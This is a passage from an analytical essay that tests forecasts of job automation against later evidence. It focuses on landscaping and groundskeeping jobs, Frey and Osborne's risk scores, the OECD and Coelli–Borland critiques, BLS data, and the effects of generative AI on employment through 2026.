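The reader who defended the MarketWatch figures wrote that nobody could soundly predict when employers would deploy the missing technology, but "that does not mean that they won't". He added that cars had replaced horse-drawn carriages in less than two decades.

Brooks answered that nobody can refute a claim about a big risk if the claim needs no evidence. At some point, he wrote, people have to separate science fiction from reality or be "frozen by fears". This is a reasonable rule, but he applied it to superintelligence. By the same rule, robotic mowing deserved to be taken seriously in 2017, because there was evidence for it. The rule also counts against confident forecasts in both directions, since the lack of pruning robots was a good reason to doubt a 0.95 probability for the whole occupation but a weaker reason to be sure that the robots wouldn't come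 by 2037.

Another claim in the same essay shows how quickly machines can gain an ability they lack. Brooks wrote in 2017 that no program could understand a one-page program as well as a student one month into a first programming class. That was fair at the time, but by 2026 AI systems could explain, repair and write programs far longer than a page. Brooks might object to the word "understand", which is on his list of words that mislead people about machines, but he chose a beginner as the standard, and software has passed it. When he first tried ChatGPT on a programming problem, it invented functions that didn't exist. In his January 2026 scorecard he wrote that specialised coding assistants no longer caused that kind of trouble and that they had made "real progress".

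The lack of robots doing this work in 2017 was a poor guide to the future, because *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper behind today's language models, had appeared that June, three months before Brooks's essay. In January 2018, Brooks predicted that the next big thing in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027 and that someone had already written the key paper, but he had no idea it would be language models. If he couldn't foresee that breakthrough in software, he may not foresee one in robotics either.

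Code also had advantages that groundskeeping lacks. Programmers had already put enormous amounts of it online, where AI companies could use it for training. A computer can run a program and check the result in seconds, and most mistakes are easy to undo. Anyone with a laptop can start using a new coding assistant the day it comes out. A pruning robot has to learn how hard to pull on a branch, someone has to build and pay for each one, and its mistakes can injure people. Brooks told his 2025 audience that physical contact is what holds robotics back. This may be why mowing was automated first, since a mower mostly has to track its position and avoid obstacles.

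Better software can speed up that part of the work. Kubista says improved navigation lets newer commercial mowers work on open ground without buried wires or base stations, which removes one of the costs of installing them. But Brooks expects the dexterity of robots in real use to remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036.

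## What has happened to the jobs and to the estimate since?

The United States has almost as many grounds maintenance jobs as it had when Brooks wrote. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) puts the number for 2025 at 1,299,200 in the August 2026 edition of *Grounds Maintenance Workers*. The number for 2016 was 1,309,300, according to CareerPlanner's *Job Outlook for Grounds Maintenance Workers*, which copies an older edition of the same BLS handbook. The number fell by about 10,000 in nine years, or less than 1 percent.

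The main occupations within the group moved in different directions:

| Occupation | Probability of computerisation | Jobs in 2016 | Jobs in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landscaping and groundskeeping workers | 0.95 | 1,197,900 | 1,188,600 | −1% |
| Tree trimmers and pruners | 0.77 | 54,500 | 70,600 | +30% |
| Pesticide sprayers (vegetation) | 0.97 | 38,000 | 25,700 | −32% |

The changes happen to follow the order of Frey and Osborne's scores, but three occupations are too few to test those scores. Robots also probably didn't cause the fall in sprayer jobs, since autonomous spraying was only just reaching golf courses in 2026.

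In the older edition, BLS projected 10 percent growth from 2016 to 2026, which would have meant about 1.44 million jobs. In 2025 the group was still about 143,000 jobs short of that. BLS corrected its projections for self-employed workers in January 2018, so the 10 percent may have changed a little. It now projects 5 percent growth from 2025 to 2035, because it expects more demand from homeowners, corporate campuses and cities that are adding green space.

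That projection is weak evidence against MarketWatch, because citing the 5 percent against the 95 percent only compares one expectation with another. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2017) warns that its projections "are not intended to be a forecast of what the future will be". They describe what would happen under stated assumptions, including full employment.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics also runs a separate survey of employers, which leaves out the self-employed, who hold about a fifth of grounds maintenance jobs. Its *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023* gives 929,930 landscaping and groundskeeping workers, and the careers site workxyz's *Landscaping and Groundskeeping Workers* repeats a later figure of 943,430. Comparing that with the 1,197,900 of 2016 would wrongly suggest a loss of a quarter of a million jobs, because the 2016 count includes the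 self-employed.

Median pay for grounds maintenance workers rose from $12.90 an hour in May 2016 to $19.27 in May 2025. Some of that increase is inflation, but employers don't seem to have been learning to do without these workers. Higher pay also gives employers more reason to buy robot mowers.

### How fast the jobs would have to go

A fall from one million jobs to 50,000 leaves 5 percent of them. At a constant rate over 20 years, that means losing about 14 percent of the remaining jobs every year, since 0.05^(1/20) is about 0.86. Over 10 years, the rate is 26 percent a year. At the slower rate, a million jobs in 2017 would have become about 300,000 by 2025.

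New technology rarely spreads at an even pace, so missing that path does not refute the forecast, and the story's window runs until 2037. But each year without a decline means the later decline must be faster. To get from 1,188,600 landscaping and groundskeeping workers in 2025 to 50,000 in 2037, the occupation would have to shrink by about 23 percent a year. To get there by 2027, it would have to lose about 80 percent of its workers in each of two years, so the early end of the window is almost certainly ruled out.

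BLS expects about 162,500 openings a year for grounds maintenance workers, nearly all to replace people who retire or move to other work. If every employer stopped hiring tomorrow and people kept leaving at that rate, the number of jobs would shrink by roughly 12 percent a year, to about 280,000 in 2037. Reaching 50,000 would take mass layoffs as well as a complete hiring freeze. Even farming took roughly a century to shrink that much as a share of the workforce.

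### Sixty-five million jobs

Across the whole economy, roughly 65 million jobs are in the high-risk category. The Associated Press' *November jobs report* (2026) put unemployment that month at 4 percent, or 6.9 million people. Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that economists at the bank Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, which is about a third of 1 percent of the 65 million.

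Neither number measures automation. The unemployment rate is the share of the labour force without a job and looking for one, whatever the cause. A cashier who loses her job to a self-service till raises the rate only until she finds another job or stops looking. In November the rate fell while employers cut 6,000 jobs, because the labour force shrank by about 178,000 (Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*).

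Goldman's count includes only cases where a company announced layoffs and named AI as the reason, so it misses hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. It can also include layoffs made for other reasons if the company named AI. Andy Challenger, whose firm tracks layoff announcements, said in April that the money for those roles was going to AI, whether or not AI was replacing the jobs. His firm's monthly figure for AI-attributed cuts fell from a record 38,579 in May to 1,265 in October, a bigger swing than one would expect if the figure tracked what machines can do.

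Goldman's own model is probably the better guide. In June it estimated AI's net drag at about 11,000 jobs a month in the affected industries. At that rate it would take nearly 500 years to reach 65 million, though there is no reason to think the rate will stay constant. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, reported that Joseph Briggs of Goldman found that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns. If Briggs is right, a year without a recession is weak evidence about the next ten.

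### Nine percent or forty-seven?

Researchers disputed the 47 percent estimate long before there were layoffs to count. The best-known rival estimate, 9 percent, came in 2016 from Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn, writing for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They objected that machines take over tasks rather than whole occupations, and that even a high-risk occupation can include many tasks that are hard to automate.

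They used a survey in which workers report what they do at work, estimated how those tasks relate to Frey and Osborne's scores, and gave each worker a separate probability of automation. Wolters (2020), in *Robots, Automation, and Employment*, reports that they found 9 percent of jobs in OECD countries at high risk, ranging from 6 percent in South Korea to about 12 percent in Austria and Germany. A 2017 follow-up also found 9 percent for the United States. In later work for the OECD, Ljubica Nedelkoska and Glenda Quintini estimated about 14 percent across its countries.

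Scoring workers by their individual tasks can lower the number counted as high risk. Suppose an occupation has 100 workers and a score of 0.9, which is above the 0.7 cut-off. If the occupation is scored as a whole, all 100 workers count as high risk. But suppose 70 of them also spend time advising customers, which lowers their individual scores to 0.6. If each worker is scored separately, only the other 30 count as high risk.

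Two economists at the University of Melbourne doubt that this apparent improvement explains the fall from 47 to 9 percent. In a footnote to *Behind the headline number* (2019), Coelli and Borland attribute most of the difference to the survey, which sorts workers into only 39 broad occupation groups and asks about a limited set of tasks. If one group contained two equally large occupations, scored 0.95 and 0.35, Frey and Osborne would call half of those workers high risk. A researcher who couldn't tell the two occupations apart would give everyone a score near the average, 0.65, and find nobody at high risk. Some of the fall is therefore due to the survey's lack of detail.

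Coelli and Borland also question the 47 percent estimate, showing that it depends heavily on the cut-off. The high-risk share is 64 percent with a threshold of 0.5, 31 percent at 0.9 and 17 percent at 0.95. They think the bunching of scores near 0 and 1 more likely comes from the type of model and the nearly even split in the labels. Frey and Osborne had interpreted it as a sign of two waves of automation with a plateau between them.

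Coelli and Borland mainly object to the 70 hand labels. The official description of accountants, whom the researchers labelled fully automatable, lists 17 tasks, including interviewing staff and advising management. Coelli and Borland also object to the assumption that big data is available. Collecting information is a large part of many of the professional jobs labelled fully automatable, so the assumption leaves out some of the work that would have to be automated. Wolters makes the same point about taxi drivers, whose label depends on vast amounts of data about roads, weather and driving that someone first has to gather.

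The OECD figures have the same problem, because they are based on Frey and Osborne's scores, which depend on the same 70 labels. The three numbers are closer to one set of opinions processed in three ways than to independent estimates.

Other researchers analyzed the scores differently. *Opening the Frey/Osborne Black Box* (2016) split each occupation's score into scores for its tasks and found some odd results, such as 96 percent for compensation and benefits managers. *The Future of Employment Revisited* (2021) used a survey of Austrian experts to trace the differences between forecasts to the choice of model. Its introduction says that Frey and Osborne concluded that "half of US employment will be automated within the next 20 years", so the MarketWatch reading had also entered the research literature.

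In 2017 the consultancy McKinsey tried to allow for the cost of the machines and the time employers take to adopt them. It based its adoption speeds on products such as airbags, colour televisions and dishwashers, and estimated that automation would displace between 10 million and 800 million jobs worldwide by 2030. The range reflects how uncertain the estimate was, but it is too wide for anyone to plan around.

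### The scores against later employment

Coelli and Borland also checked the scores against what happened next, comparing the probability of computerisation for each of 701 occupations with its change in US employment from 2013 to 2018. They tested only whether occupations with higher scores did worse than the others.

Occupations with a score near 0 grew by about 13 percent over the five years, and those with a score near 1 grew by about 6 percent. Occupations in the high-risk category grew by 7.4 percent as a group. The number of personal care aides, one of the occupations in that category, nearly doubled, from 1.14 million to over 2 million.

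Even the slight relationship with Frey and Osborne's score mostly disappeared when Coelli and Borland accounted for whether jobs were routine, meaning that the work follows explicit rules. An older theory holds that computers replace routine work. Routine office and sales jobs grew by only about 1 percent, while the other groups grew by 11 or 12 percent. Grounds maintenance is non-routine manual work, so the older theory would have put it among the safer jobs.

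They also found that the third of jobs needing the least dexterity and awkward movement grew about 6 percentage points more slowly than the middle third. That fits Frey and Osborne's theory better than it fits their scores, although the jobs needing the most dexterity didn't grow fastest.

Five years is a short test, and it fell in a period of growth. Michael Handel of BLS studied a longer period in *Growth trends for selected occupations considered at risk from automation* (2022) and found little evidence of dramatic trends in the jobs that people thought most vulnerable to AI and new robots. His data ran from 1999 to just before the pandemic, with projections to 2029 (Conversable Economist, 2022). Neither test includes data from after ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

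### After generative AI

Frey and Osborne returned to their 2013 study in *Generative AI and the future of work* (2024). They still expected many jobs to be automated, but "not because of the latest wave of Generative AI", they wrote in a summary for the University of Oxford. They thought the obstacles they had listed in 2013 would keep limiting machines unless there were major breakthroughs. Frey told Fortune (2023) that generative AI was suited to "sequels rather than breakthroughs". He expected companies to confine it for now to lower-stakes work such as customer service, or to warehouses, where engineers can simplify the surroundings (Oxford Martin School).

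The forecast about customer service has held up. Goldman now sees AI dragging on employment there, but also in marketing, graphic design and some tech jobs. Graphic design is a difficult case for the view that creativity protects jobs from automation. The reappraisal moves closer to Brooks's view on physical work, which makes the 0.95 for landscaping even harder to defend.

Frey and Osborne's scores already put office work at greater risk than manual work. By Coelli and Borland's count, 81 percent of routine office and sales employment was in the high-risk category in 2013, compared with 61 percent of routine manual and 49 percent of non-routine manual employment. The outlook has since changed for managers, professionals and technicians, a group that includes graphic designers and software developers. Only 12 percent of that group was in the high-risk category.

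Young workers seem to be affected first. Unemployment among young tech workers is now higher than among tech workers as a whole. Faisal (2026), in *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023*, reports that an August 2026 study from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab put employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed occupations about 19 percent below where it would otherwise have been.

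It is less clear how far the effects have spread. In August Goldman called them "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers", but by late October it reported in a memo that they were reaching finance, telecoms and administrative services. Wilkins (2026) cites both assessments in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, but is wary of blaming AI for all the job losses because there is still little evidence that the tools make offices more productive. Goldman expects much more to come. In June it raised its estimate of the jobs that generative AI could displace to over 9 percent, or 15 million (PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs* (2026)). The match with the OECD's 9 percent is a coincidence, because the OECD estimated the share of jobs at high risk and Goldman estimated displacement.

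Goldman does not rank landscaping, but none of the affected fields it lists involves outdoor work. Landscapers also tend to work in businesses that are slow to adopt AI. A quarter of US workplaces use it, and over 60 percent of computing and publishing firms do. But growth in AI use has slowed among businesses with fewer than ten employees, and many grounds workers are self-employed.

AI has so far created extra work for some manual workers. Goldman estimates that construction jobs tied to data centres have risen 319,000 above their normal trend since 2022. DeKorne's 2017 list of disappearing jobs included carpenters and construction labourers, but AI companies are paying for more of them, at least until the data centres are finished.
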